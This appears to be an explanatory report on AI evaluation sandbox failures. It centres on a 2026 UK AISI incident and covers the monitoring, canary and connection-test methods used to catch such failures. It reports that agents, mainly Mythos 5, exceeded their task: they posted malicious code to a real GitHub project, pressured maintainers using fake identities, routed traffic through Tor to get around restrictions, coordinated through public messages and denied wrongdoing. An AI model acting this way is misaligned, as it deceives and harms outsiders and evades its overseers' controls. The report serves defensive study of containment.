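These studies avoid one of the biases in breach reports, because the researchers chose the configurations without waiting for an incident. More than a third of the applications had an access fault that testing could find, even though they were popular and people could use them normally. Neither study repeated an earlier count with the same method, so the share of faulty configurations could have halved since Toyota's disclosure or not fallen at all.

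## The UK AI Security Institute's alarm on outgoing traffic

In July 2026, an alarm on outgoing traffic revealed that AI agents had been taking harmful actions against real people for about three days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing the agents, had given them internet access on purpose but didn't know what they were doing with it.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to break into. AISI tested seven models on them in 122 total runs. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems but let it reach the internet. AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

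Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions that went beyond the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence of how often the model does this than nine independent runs would be.

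Most of the actions belonged to one effort by a Mythos 5 agent. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report with a 34.5-hour timeline. The agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a real project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then used fake identities to press the maintainers to accept it. A maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

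### From the alert to the shutdown

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from by passing it through several other computers. The team running the tests began reviewing that agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious proposal on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

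AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers to reach its count of 19 actions. The runs contained more than 212,000 messages, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

AISI doesn't describe the rule behind the alert, but Tor would stand out on these machines. The agents had internet access to download tools, most of which come from ordinary websites, and there is rarely a good reason to disguise a test machine's traffic. Tor connections are also fairly easy to recognise, because the addresses of most of Tor's computers are public. An alert for Tor can therefore be useful even on a machine that is allowed to connect anywhere.

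The agents' earlier activity probably looked normal. A connection to GitHub looks much the same from outside whether the agent is downloading a tool or posting malicious code, because encryption hides the content. An alarm on every outside connection would have caught the attack, but it would also have gone off at every legitimate download.

AISI was also lucky. The agent's permitted connections raised no alarm, but AISI's monitoring could detect its use of Tor. The agent used Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub, which GitHub itself had presumably imposed, since AISI had left the internet open. If GitHub had accepted every request, the agent would have had less reason to use Tor, and AISI might not have noticed the attack until much later.

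Someone outside AISI also noticed the malicious code and warned on GitHub that the proposal contained malware. This was probably before AISI knew about it, because the agent still had time to post a denial and support it from a second account. But the agent was posing as an ordinary user, so the people who recognized the malware had no obvious way to know they should contact AISI.

Reading a sample of transcripts would have been more effective here than in Irregular's tests, because harmful runs were much more common. A random sample of 30 of the 122 runs would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten harmful ones. However, the runs averaged more than 1,700 messages each, and a review after they ended would have come too late to stop them.

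Another advantage of the Tor alert over a transcript review was that it didn't depend on what the model wrote. Mythos 5's written reasoning, for example, misled one of Anthropic's offline monitors. The alert also worked even though AISI still can't say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or whether it fully did.

### A permission that AISI didn't revisit

The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI's 35-page technical report highlights five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards. AISI's shorter account focuses mostly on the agents' persistence and how AISI set up the test.

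AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and writes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Willison was surprised that AISI ran the agents without any network sandboxing, but not at all surprised that they attacked real targets. He slightly overstates the lack of sandboxing. The virtual machines did nothing to protect anyone outside AISI, but they did protect its internal systems, and AISI says no agent tried to break out of them.

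The outcome was probably harder to predict for people who had run many such tests without trouble. Nobody has a reason to reconsider an old permission while models behave well under it. If a later model misuses the permission, the test still runs normally, so nothing in the test prompts a review. UK AISI did have one warning. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, sometimes by attacking systems that weren't the target.

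AISI also had no monitor designed for this evaluation. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the runs could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Such a monitor could have compared each action with the task. Creating an account under a false name and emailing a stranger clearly goes beyond downloading tools, even if every connection is permitted.

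Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real systems or avoid deceiving people. AISI says it hadn't been clear before that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The prompts in Irregular's tests falsely stated that the internet was off. As far as the published accounts show, AISI's prompts didn't, yet Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in both sets of tests. This makes it harder to attribute the model's behaviour in Irregular's tests to the false prompt alone. But the comparison is imperfect, since AISI's agent may also have believed that the people it contacted were part of the exercise.

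Some of the prompts also contained a mistake that made the agent believe it had to go outside the intended scope to solve the task. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. Cyber ranges are meant to be difficult, so people are less likely to suspect a faulty prompt when an agent makes no progress than a faulty network rule when an installation fails. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went outside the scope even though it had the instructions it needed.

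### Checks for mistaken and deliberate access

Strictly speaking, AISI's open network was not a permissive misconfiguration, because AISI had chosen to make it open. This affects which checks could have caught the problem.

| Check | Access open by mistake, as at Irregular | Access allowed on purpose, as at AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Connection test from every machine the agent can use | Finds the fault | Connects, as expected |
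| Comparison of the settings with the plan | Finds the fault | Finds no difference |
| Review of known permissions for each new model | Misses it, because nobody knows the permission exists | Can lead to narrower access |
| Alarm on any outside connection | Goes off at the first connection | Goes off constantly |
| Monitor that knows the scope of the test | Can stop the run | Can stop the run, if it judges the action correctly |

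On 7 July, UK AISI had published a case study in which its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. Such a search would not have been enough for AISI, because even a good one is unlikely to report a permission that the system's owner chose.

Anyone reviewing the permissions would have had to ask what the access was for. AISI says it gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, but the same setting let them create accounts, post code and send messages to strangers. The permission was intentional but wider than that purpose required. Frontier's allowlist, which included GitHub, had a similar weakness.

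Of the checks in the table, only the monitor could have stopped the harm in both cases, but it is the hardest to build. It can use a simple rule about addresses when all access is forbidden, but when some access is allowed, it has to classify whether a message or upload belongs to the task, and it may be wrong.

### New limits at AISI and Anthropic

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to tighten controls on internet access, add monitoring that can block actions during a run, and reassess how it designs evaluations. It reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations.

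AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges. Its staff must now justify internet access instead of treating it as the default, so if they forget to consider it, they will probably notice when a download fails.

AISI also said in August that it intended METR to carry out an independent review, but the two were still working out its scope. No findings appear to have come out by early December. AISI (2026) has published its own investigation of why Mythos 5 acted as it did, and notes that Anthropic did a separate analysis. AISI and Anthropic both have a stake in the answer, so an outside review would still be useful.

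In August, Anthropic asked its testing partners to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, and said it was following the same practices. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner will first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI's test would probably not have met that condition, because it had no monitor built to watch the runs.

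The second step came on 9 October, in Anthropic's report on Claude's unintended actions on real websites. According to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic decided to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures are in place. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) gives a stronger condition, a guarantee that Anthropic can control its agents. The forum's version seems more realistic, since a company can confirm that particular measures work but can hardly guarantee how every agent will behave.

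The October decision covers more than hacking tests because the problem also arose in other tasks. The cases Anthropic described in detail came from tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Most involved what Anthropic calls persistence, where a model that can't finish a task within its restrictions works around them instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network limits might have prevented some of these failures. But it points out that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it can't rely on clear prompts alone.

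### Whether realistic tests need the internet

The argument for deliberately allowing internet access is that real attackers use the internet to download tools, look up known weaknesses and research their targets. A model tested without it may appear less dangerous than it is, and a government that relies on the result could be unprepared when somebody misuses the model. AISI disabled the classifiers for the same reason. The argument is strongest for an organisation like AISI, whose job is to find out what models can do before the public gets them.

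One reply is that the people the agent contacted had not agreed to take part. Testers aren't entitled to let a model deceive real people just because it may be informative to measure how well it does so. Open access can also make the measurement worse, because models may search the web for solutions, as they did in AISI's earlier tests.

The need for realism also doesn't justify every kind of access. Testers can let an agent download tools through a filter that blocks uploads, put copies of useful websites inside the range, and simulate people to test behaviour such as social engineering. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on, as Mythos 5 tried to do on GitHub. A simulation can evidently reveal this tendency without putting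 a real project at risk.

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation, and building a convincing copy of the internet is a lot of work, so some tests may still need a live connection. That connection is much easier to justify when the tester can say which sites the agent needs, what it may do there, and who or what will stop it if it goes further. AISI could have kept most of the realism it wanted with narrower access and a monitor, which is roughly what it has now chosen.

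The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, covers tests in which agents have network access or reduced safeguards. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures. AISI went from alert to shutdown in an hour, which was fast, but a rehearsed shutdown only helps after somebody has noticed a problem.

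Some security experts think the most capable models may need test environments with no outside connection at all, because OpenAI's models got past ordinary network restrictions (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). OpenAI has since moved its training and evaluation of frontier models to offline environments. Even so, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that agents assigned to test the new boundaries found novel paths to the internet.

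## Connection tests, canaries and deliberate faults

OpenAI learned of the new paths out of its offline environments because it had told agents to look for them. Ordinary work seldom involves trying something forbidden, so somebody has to try it on purpose.

### Connections that should fail

Anthropic publishes a container for running Claude Code, with a firewall that blocks outgoing connections except to a short list of sites. According to Anthropic's *Development containers*, the container checks these rules when it starts. In the copy of the script on CodeFactor, a code-review site, the check is only a few lines long. After setting the rules, the script tries to open example.com, which should be blocked. If the page loads, the script prints an error and exits with a failure code, so excess access produces the kind of error people notice.

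Most people test whether a network allows permitted connections rather than whether it blocks forbidden ones. After setting up a sandbox, an administrator will usually try a download from the package server and consider the job done if it works. A log of refused connections doesn't help much either, because it can be empty if the agent never tried anything forbidden or if there is no filter.

| Check | Filter works | Filter is missing | Filter is too strict |
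|---|---|---|---|
| Download from a permitted server | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Log of refused connections | Empty unless the agent tries a forbidden site | Empty | Fills up |
| Connection to a forbidden site | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

Only the connection to a forbidden site reliably distinguishes a working filter from a missing one.

A connection test can also pass for the wrong reason. If example.com is down, name lookup is broken, or the program that fetches the page isn't installed, the attempt fails and the tester concludes that the firewall works. Making a permitted connection with the same program from the same machine rules out most of these explanations. The example script for Kubernetes' Agent Sandbox tests both a blocked and a permitted connection, presumably for this reason.

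A passing test also shows only that the connection somebody tried was blocked. Anthropic's container allows outgoing name lookups and SSH, a protocol for logging in to other machines, and its list of permitted sites includes GitHub. An agent inside it could probably have downloaded the answers that Kimi K3 found, even though the script would correctly report that example.com was blocked. The tester has to work out which routes matter, including any site that hosts the test's solutions and every machine the agent might control, such as the targets in Irregular's tests.

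### How often to test

Anthropic's script runs when the container starts, so it won't catch later changes. Safety engineers have a similar problem with equipment that acts only in an emergency. A valve that should close at high pressure can rust open, and the plant will run normally until the pressure gets too high. Engineers therefore test such equipment at regular intervals and estimate the fraction of time it will have an undetected fault.

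HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the usual approximation:

average fraction of time in an undetected fault ≈ λT/2

Here λ is the rate at which faults appear and T is the time between tests. If λT is small, it is roughly the chance that a fault appears between one test and the next. The fault is equally likely to start at any point in that interval, so on average it lasts for half the interval.

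Suppose, to invent some figures, that a company's sandbox becomes too open once every 200 weeks on average.

| Time between tests | Share of time open | Time open per year |
|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 6.5% | About 24 days |
| 4 weeks | 1% | About 4 days |
| 1 week | 0.25% | About 22 hours |
| 1 day | 0.04% | About 3 hours |

If this company runs 1,000 agents a week and tests every six months, an average of 65 of those agents each week will have more access than intended. With weekly tests, the average will be two or three.

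The approximation comes from a longer formula, which *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics* derives by averaging the chance that a fault has already appeared over the whole interval:

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

For tests every 26 weeks, the full formula gives 6.2% and the shortcut 6.5%, so the shortcut is good enough. The shortcut becomes less accurate as the interval grows. With a test every 200 weeks, it gives 50%, while the full formula gives about 37%.

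HSE limits the approximation to equipment needed no more than about once a year, and assumes that repairs are quick compared with the time between tests. Agents may run into a sandbox's limits many times a day and could use an opening within hours of its appearance, so a low percentage doesn't mean that an incident is unlikely.

The formula also assumes that faults appear at a steady rate, but misconfigurations mostly appear when somebody changes something, such as moving a test to another provider. Irregular's tests apparently lacked isolation from the start, so a connection test before the first run would probably have revealed the problem in at least some of them. Testing after every change and before every run makes more sense than testing on a fixed schedule, although scheduled tests are still useful for changes that nobody announced.

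The largest error is probably assuming that a test finds every fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this assumption "overly optimistic for many applications", partly because creating a real emergency in a plant to test the equipment can be dangerous. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, account for this by dividing faults into those that the regular test can reveal and those that remain until a rarer, more thorough overhaul.

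To continue the invented example, suppose the company's weekly connection test can detect 80% of the faults, and the rest remain until a full review every two years. The detectable faults leave the sandbox open 0.2% of the time and the rest leave it open 5.2% of the time. The total, 5.4%, is hardly better than a perfect test every six months would achieve. Running the same test daily would reduce it by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the company would gain far more by adding the routes its test leaves out.

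### Opening a port on purpose

A connection test can show that a control works, but not whether anyone would notice if it stopped working. Aaron Rinehart's team at UnitedHealth Group, a large US health company, investigated this by deliberately creating faults. Rinehart took the idea from chaos engineering, a practice developed at Netflix in which engineers cause failures to find out how a system responds. The team's open-source tool, ChaoSlingr, included an experiment that opened an unauthorised port, a numbered entry point where a machine accepts connections.

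According to slides by Rinehart (2020), the team wrote down that it expected the company to detect the change immediately, block it and raise an alert. In an interview for The Secure Developer's *Security Chaos Engineering*, Rinehart said the team had expected the firewalls to catch the change every time, but they caught and blocked it only about 60% of the time. The company was new to Amazon's cloud, and the settings for its commercial and non-commercial systems had drifted apart. A configuration management tool that the company barely paid for caught and blocked the change every time.

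The company's security staff received an alert but couldn't tell which system it came from, because the network hid the original address. Identifying the system could have taken between 30 minutes and three hours. The team fixed this by adding the missing details to the alert.

Dicken and Rinehart (2020), in *Applied Security*, give the same 60% figure. It comes from a single company and is rough, because neither account includes the number of ports the team opened or the detection rate after any repairs. Rinehart also has a commercial interest in the method, since he later co-founded a company that sells tools for such experiments. Whatever the exact rate, the company had believed its firewalls would catch every such change, and it learned without having an incident that they missed some.

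Rinehart also points out that a deliberate fault has a known starting time. In a real incident, people know when they detected the problem but often not when it began, as with Irregular's open network. A team that creates the fault itself can measure how long its colleagues or tools take to detect it.

Such experiments can also test logging. In SE Radio's *Aaron Rinehart on Security Chaos Engineering* (2021), Rinehart describes an engineer at Pinterest who turned off logging for individual services, expecting the company to detect this immediately. Apparently it didn't, since Rinehart comments that most other people wouldn't have noticed either. He explains that people tend to look at the total volume of logs, so they can miss one service that has stopped logging.

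UnitedHealth's experiment found faults at one point in time, and they could have come back. To prevent this, Jamie Dicken's team at Cardinal Health, another US health company, set up continuous checks. For each security control, the team agrees on a standard with the people responsible, writes an automated check and displays the results on a dashboard. If compliance drops, the team records it as a risk that somebody must address. Dicken compares the checks to the automated tests programmers run before releasing new code.

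Deliberate faults can cause damage. Rinehart describes a bank that was nervous about such an experiment, so it switched off a server only in its test environment. The bank's live system went down, apparently because it depended on the test server by mistake, but everyone who could repair it was in the room. In an agent sandbox, the equivalent experiment would be to allow access to a forbidden site and see whether an alarm goes off. Using a simple script inside the sandbox would be much safer than using a capable agent.

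### A stolen key at Grafana Labs

Connection tests and deliberate faults work only if someone thinks of the right fault to look for. Someone can plant a canary without knowing about the fault, but they have to guess what an intruder will touch.

On 26 April 2025, somebody used an automated GitHub workflow at Grafana Labs, a company that makes monitoring software, to run outside code in a trusted environment and copy credentials from it. The company's *Grafana security update* (2025) describes the workflow as recently enabled. Grafana Labs had used a riskier setting where a safer one existed, and the setting had caused no apparent trouble until then.

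Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) explains how the company detected the break-in. It had planted keys for Amazon's cloud among the secrets it stores on GitHub. Some were available across the whole organisation, to reveal a break-in, and others belonged to a single code repository, to show where it had happened. The attacker took the secrets and ran TruffleHog, a program that checks whether credentials work. TruffleHog sent Amazon a request to identify the owner of one of the planted keys, which set off the alarm.

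The alert reached Grafana Labs' chat system in real time and led the security team to the exact entry point. The company says it contained the intrusion within minutes, but doesn't give a precise timeline. According to its post-incident review, this happened on a weekend, but some engineers in other time zones were awake and responded almost immediately. The investigation ended on 12 May and found no changes to the code and no access to production systems or customer data.

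TruffleHog can recognise some free canary keys without contacting Amazon, so those keys would not have raised an alarm. Grafana Labs had moved to a paid service, partly to get keys that such tools can't recognise.

The canary detected the intruder, and Grafana Labs found the faulty workflow only by investigating the alert. Without an attack, the workflow could have stayed vulnerable without triggering any of the thousands of canaries. The company therefore also required checks of its workflows with two programs that look for unsafe settings, which can find such a fault before anyone exploits it.

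An investigation prompted by an alarm can still miss something. In May 2026, Grafana Labs detected another intrusion, which came through a malicious software package. The company replaced many of its access tokens but missed one because it had wrongly judged that a workflow was unaffected. The attackers used that token to get into the company's code repositories, and Grafana Labs received a ransom demand five days after it detected the intrusion.

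### Whether agents take the bait

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested canaries against AI agents. In the main experiment, a small model tried to export records from a mock database. The database's debugging page leaked a working key in 20 sessions, was removed in another 20, and leaked a canary key in the last 20.

| Debugging page | Agent exported the records | System caught and blocked the agent |
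|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak accounted for all the prevention, and the canary added detection. The agent went undetected in one session, where it read the page with the canary but then tried a key that the system didn't recognise. With a sample of only 20, this result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 76% to 99%.

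The position of the canary seems to matter a lot. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys next to the real weakness, including a fake backup file. A somewhat larger model ignored them all, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi ran only one session for each arrangement of decoys, but it is plausible that an agent that already has a working route has no reason to explore. For the same reason, an agent that can reach the internet may never open a canary file in its sandbox.

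Some legitimate agents also trigger canaries. In another trial, Ghifiardi gave a legitimate agent the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debugging page anyway, used the key it found there instead and was blocked. A legitimate agent in a different trial saw the canary and left it alone. People cause false alarms too. Several Grafana Labs employees set off canaries by looking around before the company had announced that the canaries were in place. Ghifiardi recommends a response that is easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block used in these experiments.

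These results come from two small models and one artificial target, and in the main experiment the instructions told the agent where to look. More capable agents may be harder to catch. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that attacking agents can recognise and avoid honeypots (whole decoy systems), and cites work in which agents skip machines they suspect.

Even suspecting decoys can affect behaviour. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes the Tularosa Study, in which professional hackers spent two days attacking copies of a simulated network. Those who believed deception was present were more likely to become confused, frustrated and unsure of themselves. If agents react at all similarly, decoys could distort capability test results. They might also give a model another reason to treat real systems as fake, as Mythos 5 did.

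Canaries have a more basic problem in capture-the-flag tests, where the agent is supposed to steal credentials. A key planted inside the simulated network would raise an alarm during permitted work. The canary would have to be outside that network, and an agent could use the internet for hours without touching it. If a sandbox is supposed to be closed, an alert on every outside connection is more useful. Where some access is allowed, a narrower rule can still work, as AISI's Tor alert did.

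All these alarms have the same weakness as the log of refused connections. If the system that watches the canaries breaks, no alerts arrive, which is also what people expect when there is no intruder. Grafana Labs advises triggering a few canaries after planting them to confirm that the alert arrives.

### Proving that no path exists

Cloud providers offer tools that check a network without sending traffic. Amazon's Network Access Analyzer, for example, reads the settings of a customer's cloud network, including its routes and firewall rules, and works out which paths they allow. The customer can use it to check whether any path leads from a group of machines to the internet. If the analysis is correct and finds no such path, it proves that the settings allow no connection to any address and port it covers, whereas a connection test checks only one at a time.

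This kind of analysis suits permissive faults because it can find an open path that nobody has used. It also doesn't require a running agent, so an administrator can repeat it after every change to the settings.

The proof covers only the settings, which the network may not enforce. In sandbox-runtime, the user's empty allowlist was correct, but the program did not enforce it. Similarly, if a Kubernetes cluster lacks a network plugin that enforces its policies, an analysis of those policies could prove that a pod is isolated even though it can connect to any address. A connection test would reveal both faults.

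Amazon's tool analyzes Amazon's network, but it can't be expected to account for every rule in a proxy or sandbox program that the customer runs on a machine. GitLab warned about flaws in permitted services, which the tool also can't detect.

Finally, somebody has to specify which paths should not exist. For a sandbox with no internet access, one simple rule is enough, and it would have been easy to write for Irregular's tests. Specifying this for a sandbox that needs some access is much harder, because a precise list of the permitted paths is almost a second allowlist, and its author can repeat the mistakes in the first.

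### Anthropic's requirements for testing partners

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published a set of practices that combines several of these methods. It had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, which don't apply to customers who use its models with the safeguards on. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

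By default, the sandbox should have no internet access. It may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the sandbox. The incidents strongly support this requirement, because all seven runs depended on an open connection.

Partners should also verify the configuration before every evaluation. The fault at Irregular lasted for months without a check, which is good evidence for checking at all. Nobody seems to have published how often such checks find a fault, so repeating them every time is a matter of judgement. It is easy to defend, because a connection test takes seconds and a harmful run can affect real companies.

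A more unusual requirement is that the model being tested first look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. It analyses the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants this done under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI's discovery of new paths supports having the model search for weaknesses. However, Opus 4.7 didn't stop when it recognised a real target, so the supervision is probably more important than the model's report.

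Partners must confirm that each task is solvable. The broken container in OpenAI's test of o1 and the research model that lost its target are good evidence for this. But that model's target went offline halfway through the task, so checking in advance isn't enough. The agent also needs a working way to stop.

Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic asks partners to phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, as it did in Irregular's tests, an instruction still applies even though the claim would be false.

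Anthropic's replays suggest that stating the scope helps, but that the effect can fade within a few turns. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of the two phrasings at the start of a long run, so its preference for instructions is a judgement, though a sensible one.

A monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, alert a person to any violation and end the run. AISI's experience shows that a live alert can stop an incident already under way, but Anthropic has reported testing its live monitors only on past incidents.

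Some of the requirements on Anthropic's list overlap with METR's advice on verifying isolation and the Australian government's warning about prompts. The list has no equivalent of the ChaoSlingr experiment, which would require the partner to open the network on purpose and check whether the monitor ends the run. A partner could therefore meet every requirement without knowing how long an open connection would go unnoticed.
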